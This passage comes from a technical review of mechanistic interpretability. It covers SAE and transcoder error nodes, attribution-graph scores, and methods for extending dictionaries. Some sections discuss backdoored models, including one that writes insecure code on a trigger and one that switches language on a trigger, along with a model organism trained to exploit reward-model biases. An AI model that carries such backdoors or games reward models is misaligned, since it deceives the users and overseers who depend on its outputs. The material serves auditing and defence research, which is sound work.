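Here M is the full model, ∅ is the empty circuit, with every node ablated, and each m is an average over prompts. If the full model scores 4.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 2.5, faithfulness is 0.5. The test left out the first third of each circuit because early nodes mostly respond to specific words, and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

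The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, in four kinds of sentence. Feature circuits with about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, and those with about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. Neuron circuits needed roughly 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to explain half of each model's performance. But an error node counts as one node even though it can hold as much information as a whole activation, which favours the feature circuits in this comparison, so Marks and colleagues also tested them without error nodes.

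Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the models and limited how well any circuit could perform, however many features it included. Removing only the error nodes of attention and feed-forward outputs did less damage. This makes sense because the error at a feed-forward output holds only what the SAE missed in that block's contribution, while the residual-stream error holds what the SAE missed in everything written to the stream so far. A signal that enters at layer 5 and stays in the stream can appear in the error at every later layer, and removing the error at any one of those layers stops the signal from reaching the layers after it.

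Marks and colleagues also did the reverse, ablating nodes in the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. Removing only a few nodes eliminated the models' performance on the task, even when they left every error term in place. The behaviour also depended on the residual-stream errors, so the verb choice seems to need both features and errors. Ablating features can therefore remove a behaviour even when an error node has a large effect on it.

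Circuits small enough for people to read explain much less. For sentences with a relative clause, such as "The girls that the teacher sees", Marks and colleagues chose circuits they could label by hand, with 86 nodes for Pythia-70M and 223 for Gemma-2-2B. Both had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning they recovered only about a fifth of the model's performance. Their features form a plausible algorithm. They detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry this information past the end of the clause, and promote matching verbs.

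### What the errors do in the agreement circuit

Another group examined the error nodes in Gemma-2-2B's circuit for prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb should be "go", not "goes". The most influential error nodes were at the last token. They were strongly connected to each other from layer to layer, but had few strong links to features in the early part of the circuit. The researchers suspected that this chain of errors was gradually building a "plural subject" feature that the SAE could detect only at layer 18.

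They first had to deal with a problem in their faithfulness measure, which they calculated for each prompt and then averaged. A prompt on which the full model barely preferred the right verb therefore had a denominator close to zero. Suppose the empty circuit scores 0.5 on three prompts, the full model scores 6, 6 and 0.6, and the circuit scores 3, 3 and 1.5. The three faithfulness values are 0.45, 0.45 and 10, which average 3.6. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator, as in the formula of Marks and colleagues, gives 0.54.

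The researchers solved this by keeping only prompts where the full model's score was above 4, which left 16,433 of 50,538. On these prompts, the average faithfulness of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. All the results below apply to prompts on which the model was confident.

In the main experiment, they mean-ablated the residual-stream error nodes at the last token in every layer but the final two, which reduced faithfulness to 0.13. With the ablation still in place, they restored selected features to their original values. Restoring the plural-subject feature did not completely repair the behaviour, as it should have if the errors served only to build that feature. It took about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 to raise faithfulness to roughly 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the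 details of the ablation. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect.

This suggests that much of the errors' influence on the verb passes through features a few layers later. If so, ablating features could show no effect at layer 14 but a clear effect at layer 19, because by then the signal has moved from the error into the features. An investigator who finds no effect at one layer should therefore repeat the ablation at later layers before concluding that the error term carries the behaviour all the way to the output.

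The restoration is weaker evidence about how the model normally computes those features. Setting features related to the subject's number to their correct values late in the model supplies the answer, so it could repair many kinds of earlier damage. The errors may also affect the output by another route that the restoration bypasses. The researchers acknowledged this second problem from the start and treated the experiment as a test that could refute their hypothesis but not prove it.

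They also ablated the errors in ranges of consecutive layers. Ablating short ranges in the early and middle layers did only mild damage. Ablating eight layers at once did much more, especially for layers 11 to 18, where faithfulness fell to about 0.3. Ablating features over equally long ranges did less damage, even when attribution patching gave those features a larger total effect. In the published circuit, attention moves the subject's number to the last token only at layer 16, so much of the effect of ablating the errors in layers 11 to 18 may come from layers 16 to 18.

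The researchers considered three explanations for what the errors contain, starting with cross-layer superposition, which Anthropic proposed in its work on crosscoders. A model may build a feature over several layers, so an SAE at an intermediate layer receives only the part built so far. To test this, they tried to train a crosscoder on several layers at once, but abandoned the attempt because many of its features never became active.

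Alternatively, the errors may contain ordinary intermediate features that the SAEs failed to learn. The researchers found this less convincing because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss the same features, even though verb agreement is very common in text. But repeated omission is less surprising than it seems, because those SAEs share a training objective and receive nearly the same signal at each layer. If a direction is too weak to be worth a feature at layer 8, it may well be too weak at layers 9 and 10.

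Finally, the errors could contain redundant older versions of features that the model learned early in training and never removed. The large effect of ablating the errors counts against this, since losing a backup should do little harm while the main mechanism still works.

A critic of the study objected that the nonlinear part of an SAE's error may consist mostly of the SAE's own mistakes rather than features of the model. If this part explains the results, the error terms may matter only because they keep activations in the range that later layers normally receive. Removing them would then impair the model even if they contained no information about the subject.

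The researchers replied that patching only the error nodes with their values from a prompt with the other kind of subject makes the model favour the other verb. An error that only kept activations within their normal range shouldn't push the answer in a particular direction. The critic agreed that this greatly weakened the objection, but thought both effects could be present.

The reply gives good evidence that the errors carry information about the subject, but it doesn't show that any feature is missing from the dictionary. If an SAE represents a plural feature too weakly, the rest of that feature's signal goes into the error and will also favour the plural verb. Patching the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately would help distinguish these explanations, but neither side had done this.

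### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Anthropic's attribution graphs use transcoders instead of SAEs. An SAE approximates the activation it is given, whereas a transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, so its features describe a step of computation. The transcoder's error term is the difference between the block's actual output and the prediction.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's block and every later one. With x^ℓ as the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a^ℓ and the predicted output ŷ^ℓ are

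a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Replacing every feed-forward block with a transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a normalised error of about 11.5 percent. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues left out those that the original model answered wrongly or with at least 80 percent confidence. Even so, an error that looks modest at one layer can change the output when it builds up across the model.

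To study a particular prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They record the reconstruction error y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ at every layer and token and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation. The resulting model reproduces the original model's output exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this holds only for that prompt, because the errors would be different on another.

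With these parts frozen, the total input to each feature before its threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of an error vector e to a later feature t is

A = eᵀ J w_t

where J is the linear map through attention and the residual stream, and w_t is the feature's encoder vector. The graph can therefore show that an error node supplied, say, 2 of the 5 units that activated a feature.

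An attribution graph can't show what produced the error. In the original model, the error depends on the block's input, and therefore on earlier features, but the local replacement model treats it as a fixed number for each coordinate. Error nodes in the graph thus have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and Ameisen and colleagues describe them as popping "out of nowhere". Sparse feature circuits don't have this limitation because their gradients pass through the original model. In Gemma-2-2B's agreement circuit, for example, an error node at layer 24 has two very strong incoming edges. An investigator who traces a behaviour to an error node in an attribution graph could use such gradients to trace the error further back.

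Treating errors as constants also makes predictions about interventions less accurate. Ablating a feature in the original model changes the errors at later layers, but the graph treats them as fixed. When Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to the original and local replacement models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. These discrepancies may come partly from the frozen normalisation as well as the errors.

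Ameisen and colleagues also found that setting features to zero often did not change the model's answer, so they had to set them to negative multiples of their original values. They suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanisms. As with persona features, negative steering can offset a signal in the error that ablation leaves in place. If a behaviour survives ablation but stops under negative steering, possible explanations include such a signal and features that the investigator left out.

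### How the scores count error nodes

To measure how much of a graph depends on errors, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. With these values in a matrix A, the total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They derive two scores from this, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as follows:

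- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the input tokens through features alone.
- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from nodes other than errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

The replacement score falls as paths get longer, even if the error at each step stays the same size. Suppose the prompt activates one feature, which activates a second, which produces the output, and an error node supplies 20 percent of the input to each feature and to the output. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

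Cross-layer transcoders probably get much of their advantage from shortening paths rather than from leaving less error at each step. On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder and a set of ordinary per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. This calculation is rough because the scores and path lengths come from different prompts.

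Several groups have since trained transcoders on open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and reports results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares ways of choosing which features stay active.

| Transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 18-layer model, one prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 | Ameisen and colleagues |
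| Per-layer, same model and prompt | 0.37 | 0.78 | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Cross-layer, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | *CLT-Forge* |
| Cross-Layer TopK, 360 active features per token | 0.617 | 0.902 | *Cross-Layer TopK* |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, 289 active features per token | 0.578 | 0.889 | *Cross-Layer TopK* |

These figures come from different models and prompts, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A method can also score higher by having more active features. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction of the four designs but the second-best replacement score, because its 452 active features per token gave influence more paths that avoid the error nodes.

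*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs directly from the neurons in feed-forward blocks, without a dictionary. A graph that includes every neuron has no reconstruction error, so its replacement score is 1.0, but it is far too large to read. With only 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than the neurons, while TopK transcoders did not. Transcoders are useful because they can get a reasonable score from a few features that people can interpret.

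Pruning a graph also changes its scores. Researchers usually remove the less influential nodes before reading a graph, and Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors when they score the result. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with 55, their default, although the features missing from the smaller graph were in the dictionary. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a stricter version of the score, which counts only the features that the analyst has placed in labelled groups. To find out what the dictionary missed, an investigator should therefore use the unpruned graph's scores, calculated on prompts that produce the behaviour.

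Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits describe only part of a model's computation. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted its priorities substantially towards work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Examples include monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Investigators will probably have to work with large error nodes for some time.

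### Heavy error nodes in fine-tuned models

A few attribution graphs concern fine-tuned models. One such model is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model whose transcoder was trained on a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

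The dictionary captured the end of this mechanism but missed its beginning, and the same may have happened in the agreement circuit. Ablating the refusal features might well stop the refusal, while ablating features on the scrambled words might do nothing. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the errors are large because such a prompt is unlike the transcoder's training data. The same explanation would apply to a strange trigger phrase.

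The companion paper to *Circuit Tracing* includes a case closer to a planted behaviour, a model organism whose hidden goal is to get high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training. Its developers trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. The graphs linked this behaviour to a learned representation of reward-model biases, so at least part of the mechanism was visible in features. However, Anthropic's researchers had also trained SAEs on the organism itself, so the case doesn't test a base dictionary.

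*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses neurons to study the chat-tuned model Gemma 3 27B-it. The researchers wrote a short prompt on which the model can express distress, and traced a steering vector's effect through downstream neurons. They then used another language model to select neurons related to apology or distress. This finds relevant neurons but excludes any that matter without having an obvious meaning, so it doesn't show how much of the behaviour the selected neurons explain.

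None of these examples seems to compare the influence of error nodes before and after fine-tuning. An investigator could do this on an open model with *circuit-tracer*, a tool that calculates the direct effects of features, error nodes and input tokens. Error nodes often have a large influence in ordinary models too, so one with the same influence in the base model is little evidence of what fine-tuning added. An error node is worth investigating further if its influence is greater in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, and only on prompts that produce the behaviour.

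Such an error node gives the investigator a layer and a token position to examine. It doesn't explain the behaviour, because its score doesn't show whether the error contains one strong signal, hundreds of weak ones or a mistake in the dictionary's reconstruction. The score is also an estimate, so the next step is to replace the fine-tuned model's error at that layer and token with the base model's, keep everything else the same, and measure whether the behaviour weakens.

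The layer of an error node means different things in transcoder and SAE graphs. A transcoder's error belongs to the output of one feed-forward block, so a heavy node points to a computation in that block. An SAE's residual-stream error can include signals from any earlier layer. If the residual error is heavy from layer 12 to layer 20, the source is likely to be around layer 12, or at earlier tokens from which attention may have copied the signal.

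The features may not contain the whole mechanism even when the error node has little measured effect. In a sparse feature circuit, opposing signals may have cancelled. The behaviour may also depend on where the model attends, which an attribution graph takes as given. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question correctly, and the graph traced the answer to the token "B" but didn't show how the model identified option B as correct. The Gaperon trigger would pose the same problem, because attention heads gather its signal from several tokens.

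If an intervention confirms that a transcoder's error node affects the behaviour, the investigator can examine the neurons in the feed-forward block that the transcoder approximates. The block's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus a constant in some models), so a signal that the transcoder missed must come from some of those neurons. The investigator can rank them, at that layer and token, by how much their contributions changed during fine-tuning and by their effect on the behaviour. This takes much less work than building a neuron graph of the whole model. If a few neurons account for most of the effect, the investigator can ablate them even though the transcoder has no feature for the signal.

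## Extending the dictionary to recover the missing signal

Examining neurons helps when a missing signal comes from one feed-forward block. A more general remedy is to train a better dictionary and repeat the ablation. If removing a feature in the new dictionary stops the behaviour, the activation contained the signal and the first ablation missed it. Researchers have tried at least four ways to extend or replace a dictionary, and most capture considerably more of the activation. But hardly anyone has then ablated the new features to see whether a trained-in behaviour stops.

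### What a successful repair would prove

A fair comparison uses the same model, layer, tokens and prompts for both dictionaries. Suppose an investigator ablates every suspect feature in the old dictionary, keeping the error term, and the behaviour persists. Ablating one feature from the new dictionary in the same way stops the behaviour, while ablating random features of similar activation does not. The old ablation must then have missed a signal that the model uses.

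The signal need not have been in the old error term, because the new feature may overlap with old features that the investigator never suspected. If the new direction d has length one, the old dictionary divides the activation's strength along it as follows:

d · x = d · b + Σᵢ zᵢ (d · dᵢ) + d · ε

Replacing x with x − d (d · ε) removes only the old error's component along d. If this also stops the behaviour, the old error carried a signal that the behaviour depends on. If the behaviour continues, the old features probably held enough of the signal to sustain it. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the new feature would be (0, 0, 1) with activation 0.6. The old features contributed nothing in that direction, so ablating the new feature and removing the old error along it both give (3.1, 2, 0), which scores zero.

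In a search through thousands of new features, some will seem to work by chance, so the investigator should confirm the effect on new prompts and with a second SAE trained from a different random seed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) defines such a test for image models. It ablates a feature in one SAE and its closest match in another, then compares the resulting changes in the model's output. The match passes if the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the change caused by ablating the first feature. The study also tests replacements built from several features, because one SAE may split a feature that another keeps whole.

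A failed repair is harder to interpret. The new dictionary may have missed the signal too, perhaps because its training data contained too few examples or because the signal is too dense for any sparse dictionary. The behaviour may also depend on another layer, or on several redundant signals. If swapping error terms has already shown that the error carries the behaviour, a failed repair is evidence of a problem with the new dictionary. Without that experiment, it is weak evidence about where the signal is.

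### A second SAE for the error

The most direct remedy is to keep the old dictionary and train a second SAE to predict its reconstruction error on chosen texts. A researcher tried this in 2024 on Gemma 2B, using textbooks on subjects such as biology and physics. Fine-tuning the original SAE on the same textbooks recovered slightly more of the model's performance than adding a second SAE, but the original features barely changed and kept the same interpretations. The second SAE's features were rarer in web text and less similar to the original ones. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the error by adjusting many old features slightly, which leaves the investigator with no new feature to ablate.

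Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, developed the approach on larger models. Their second SAE takes the activation x as input and predicts the first SAE's error ε:

ε̂ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The combined reconstruction is x̂ + ε̂. The second decoder has no bias, so it changes the reconstruction only when one of its features is active. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the first SAE used about 50 features per token. The second added 1,024 features to the dictionary, and about five of them were active on a typical token during training. The table compares the share of variance explained by this method and by three alternatives, each trained on a billion tokens per domain.

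| Method | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian | General text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.693 | 0.571 | 0.455 | 0.719 |
| Second SAE on the error | 0.774 | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.717–0.719 |
| 1,024 features added to the original | 0.770–0.774 | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.708–0.716 |
| 1,024 features copied from a fine-tuned SAE | 0.703 | 0.590 | 0.505 | 0.702–0.719 |
| Whole SAE fine-tuned | 0.850 | 0.837 | 0.829 | 0.448–0.517 |

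Fine-tuning the whole SAE gave the best reconstruction in each domain but made reconstruction much worse on general text. Adding features to the original SAE worked about as well as training a second one, though with more active features. Koriagin and colleagues suspect that the added features compete with the old ones. A separate SAE leaves every old feature's activation unchanged, so it is better suited to the repair test. The investigator can ablate the old features, the new ones or both, and know that the new ones account only for what the old dictionary missed.

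Some of the new features seem to be missing from the old dictionary. For one that responds to oxygen in chemistry texts, the most similar old features concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. But a second SAE can also learn a near copy of an old feature if shrinkage has left part of that feature's signal in the error. In that case, the old dictionary already had the feature, but the old encoder underestimated how active it was.

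*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version in which each additional SAE takes the remaining error as input instead of the activation. This may help with signals just below a JumpReLU threshold, which disappear from the error once they exceed the threshold. A single feature computed from the activation would keep rising with the signal, but one computed from the error can fall when the signal disappears.

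Rare behaviours may not provide enough data to train a second SAE. Koriagin and colleagues found that a second SAE trained on fewer than 100 million tokens had poorly formed features and reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31 percent. The harm became negligible after about 200 million tokens. Even the most trigger-rich training set in the Gaperon experiment had only about 40 million tokens of triggered text. Koriagin and colleagues measured reconstruction, next-token loss and interpretability, but they didn't ablate the new features to test their effect on a behaviour.

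### Training on data closer to the behaviour

Another remedy is to choose better training data for the dictionary. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start from a few examples of a concept, retrieve similar passages from a large corpus, and fine-tune a general SAE on them. Their study is one of the few to test the new features by ablation. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M to identify professions from short biographies. Every professor in the biographies was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by using gender.

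Using five biographies as examples, Muhamed and colleagues retrieved 8 million tokens and fine-tuned SAEs throughout the model. They then ablated the features most responsible for the use of gender to predict profession. This increased accuracy on the worst-classified group by 12.5 percent, and the specialised SAEs worked better than general ones. This is good evidence that more relevant data can produce more effective features to ablate. However, they chose which features to remove using a balanced dataset in which gender didn't predict profession, and an auditor could only assemble such a dataset if they already knew about the unwanted behaviour.

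*Resurrecting the Salmon* trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than general SAEs of similar size and sparsity. A linear map from the activation also predicted less of their error than of the general SAEs' error, which suggests that they learned directions the general SAEs left out.

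The study reports a higher nonlinear error for the clinical SAEs, measured as a share of the activation's variance, not of the total error. The nonlinear part may therefore have grown even though the total error shrank. For example, if the total falls from 0.35 to 0.25 of the variance while the linear share of the error falls from 60 to 30 percent, nonlinear error rises from 0.14 to 0.175 of the variance. If a behaviour's signal is in the nonlinear part, training the SAE on the right domain may not recover it. The study leaves tests of causal circuits to future work.

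SAEs for chat models need different training data. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on instruction data and processed each conversation separately. The usual method joins unrelated texts into blocks of fixed length, which lets attention carry information from one text into the next. They compared three training methods by their reconstruction error on special tokens, the markers that structure a conversation. For a ReLU SAE at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they report values of 0.65, 1.51 and 5.20. These are base-2 logarithms of the mean squared error, so the differences in the error itself are much larger than they look.

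| Training method | Reported value (log₂) | Mean squared error on special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| Instruction data in blocks | 1.51 | 2.8 |
| Pretraining text in blocks | 5.20 | 36.7 |

Switching from pretraining text to instruction data reduced the error about 13-fold, and separating the conversations reduced it by a further factor of 1.8. With a JumpReLU SAE, the factors were about 17 and 3. The improvement came mostly from the change of data and was concentrated on special tokens. Across all tokens in one Llama 3.2 3B setting, the SAE trained on pretraining text had an error only about 20 percent higher than the best method's.

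Minder and colleagues found that activations on special tokens carry much of what chat-tuning adds. Li and colleagues changed the quality of the model's answers by amplifying features related to these tokens, but they did not ablate the features to test whether the model needs them.

Evidence from refusal comes closer to identifying something that a dictionary had missed. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports that Kissane and colleagues found a refusal feature in SAEs trained on chat data but not in SAEs trained on a general text corpus. This fits the finding of Galichin and colleagues that 64 base features together only partly match the refusal direction, since a base dictionary can contain a workable substitute for a feature without containing the feature itself.

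### Dictionaries for activation differences

If the base model is available, researchers can train an SAE on Δx, the difference between the two models' activations. This removes everything the models have in common, so the SAE learns only from what fine-tuning changed. In Kumar's backdoored SmolLM2-360M, the difference amounted to only about 1 percent of the activation's variance at layer 18, so representing the backdoor could do very little to reduce the reconstruction error of an SAE trained on whole activations.

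Kumar's difference SAEs reached the maximum possible detection score at that layer, even with 3,840 features instead of 30,720. This suggests the backdoor shifts activations in a fairly consistent direction. But a difference SAE learns any consistent change, so features in a base dictionary may already represent that direction. Kumar leaves it to future work to test whether removing the feature disables the backdoor.

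Such a test would be simple. The difference SAE gives Δx = b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ + ε_Δ, where ε_Δ is its own error. Subtracting its complete reconstruction from the fine-tuned activation leaves

x_F − b − Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ = x_B + ε_Δ

The investigator could start with this subtraction, since a backdoor that survives it must depend on ε_Δ or on something outside the edited site. The subtraction should include the bias b, because b can absorb a shift that fine-tuning adds to every token. If the backdoor disappears, the investigator can then subtract features one at a time.

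To connect the result with the base dictionary, the investigator would measure how much of the change along the direction that stops the backdoor lies in Δx̂ and how much in Δε. Kumar's fully fine-tuned model would suit this experiment better than the LoRA version because it wrote insecure code in all five trials with the trigger and in none of the five without it. The LoRA model also wrote insecure code in two of the five trials without the trigger.

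### Training for the model's output

All the remedies so far still reward a dictionary for reproducing activations, so a signal that is small but important can remain in the error. The end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues instead minimise

KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

where y is the model's original output distribution, ŷ is its output with the reconstruction spliced in, and φ sets the sparsity penalty. For the same number of active features, they raised GPT-2 small's loss by less than 45 percent as much as ordinary SAEs did. If the training data included the prompts that produce a fine-tuned behaviour, this objective would directly penalise an SAE for losing it.

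But an end-to-end SAE may reproduce the model's output through different computations in later layers. Braun and colleagues found that activations in those layers were much further from the originals than with ordinary SAEs. The features also differed considerably between random seeds, which suggests that many sets of features can produce similar outputs.

This can mislead even an error-preserving ablation. Suppose the behavioural score is 4(x₃ + x₄), and the model uses only x₃, with x₃ = 0.6 and x₄ = 0. An end-to-end SAE could leave the 0.6 in its error and write 0.6 into x₄ instead. Splicing in the reconstruction would still give a score of 2.4. Ablating the SAE's feature in the original activation would subtract 0.6 from x₄ and reduce the score to zero, although the model never used x₄. The investigator can catch this by comparing the feature's activation (0.6) with the original activation's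 component along the feature's direction (zero).

Braun and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty for reconstruction errors in all later layers. In the example, the residual stream would carry the misplaced 0.6 forward, and the new term would penalise it. At layer 6, an SAE trained this way used 36.8 features per token and raised the loss by 0.125. SAEs trained this way from different random starts learned similar features. Training end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

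Another option, which takes less compute, is to fine-tune a finished SAE briefly on the model's output. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that a rank-2 adapter on the SAE's weights achieved more than half the improvement from fine-tuning all the weights. A correction this simple probably improves how the SAE uses its existing features more than it adds new ones.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark took the opposite approach, freezing the SAE and training LoRA adapters on the language model around it. They trained the adapters so that the model, running on the SAE's reconstruction, would match the original model's predictions. Training on 15 million tokens closed 30 to 55 percent of the gap in loss that inserting the reconstruction had caused in Gemma 2 models. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88 percent of the improvement from adapting all the later layers.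 The method also helped when several SAEs were inserted at once, which could be useful for circuits without error nodes. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78.

One objection is that the adapted model is no longer the model under study. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the adapted model behaves more like the original than an unadapted model with the same SAE does. They also found that its later activations were slightly closer to the original model's. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to replace a model with a more interpretable version, but it doesn't show where a particular signal is represented in the original model.

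The Gaperon trigger shows how adaptation could mislead an investigator. Some SAEs had a feature that detected the trigger perfectly, but their reconstructions lost the switch to French. If the training data included the trigger, the adapters could learn to turn that detector into French output. Ablating the detector would then stop the switch in the adapted model, even if the original relied on the error term. If the data didn't include the trigger, nothing in training would teach the adapters to restore the switch. Average loss could hide either outcome, since the loss got worse on 37 percent of tokens even as it improved overall. Investigators therefore need to ablate any feature found this way in the original model too, with the error term in place.

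### Separating fine-tuning from retraining

A new dictionary differs from the old one even if the language model hasn't changed, so a new feature may be a product of retraining. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a 2026 data release, describes a way to measure this. Researchers often train an SAE at each checkpoint of fine-tuning, starting from the previous SAE, and interpret changes in its features as changes in the model. The control retrains the base SAE by the same procedure on activations from the frozen base model, so any drift in this run must come from retraining.

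For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, the control reproduced 95.1 percent of the apparent drift, or 91.3 percent after a correction for inactive features that couldn't move. Only the small remainder could be due to fine-tuning. The exact share may not apply to other models, because the experiment repeated the SAE training with different random starts but didn't repeat the fine-tuning.

Drift alone can't make an ablation stop a behaviour, but it can mislead an investigator about the origin of a feature whose ablation does. A control for the repair test is to train a second new dictionary on the base model, with the same prompts and settings. If ablating one of its features in the fine-tuned model also stops the behaviour, the base model already had a usable direction that the old dictionary missed. If only the dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model yields such a feature, and this holds across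 several random starts, fine-tuning probably added the direction or made it much more prominent.

### When the behaviour is unknown

Most of these remedies require examples of the behaviour, which an auditor looking for a hidden behaviour may not have. Random text won't help much if the trigger is rare. Kumar trained on 250,000 tokens, and a random sample of that size has a 78 percent chance of missing a trigger that occurs once in a million tokens. Difference dictionaries have the same limitation, because the two models may behave alike until the trigger appears.

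After narrow fine-tuning, the average activation difference on ordinary text often reveals the topic of the training data, as described earlier. An investigator could then collect or generate text on that topic to train a second SAE. This is less likely to work if the model was trained on mixed data or if the trigger is unrelated to the training topic.

Changing the loss can also help an SAE learn from rare examples that nobody has labelled. Muhamed and colleagues replace the average loss over N examples with a tilted one:

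(1/t) log((1/N) Σᵢ exp(t Lᵢ))

As t approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. In ordinary training, each token has a weight of 0.1 percent. With t = 1, the badly reconstructed token has a weight of 89 percent, so training strongly pushes the SAE to represent it.

Muhamed and colleagues found that SAEs trained this way detected concepts better but controlled them less precisely. The tilted loss gives more weight to any token with a large error, including tokens whose massive activations are unrelated to the behaviour. It could also miss a planted signal like the one in the worked example, where the error was small but accounted for the whole score.
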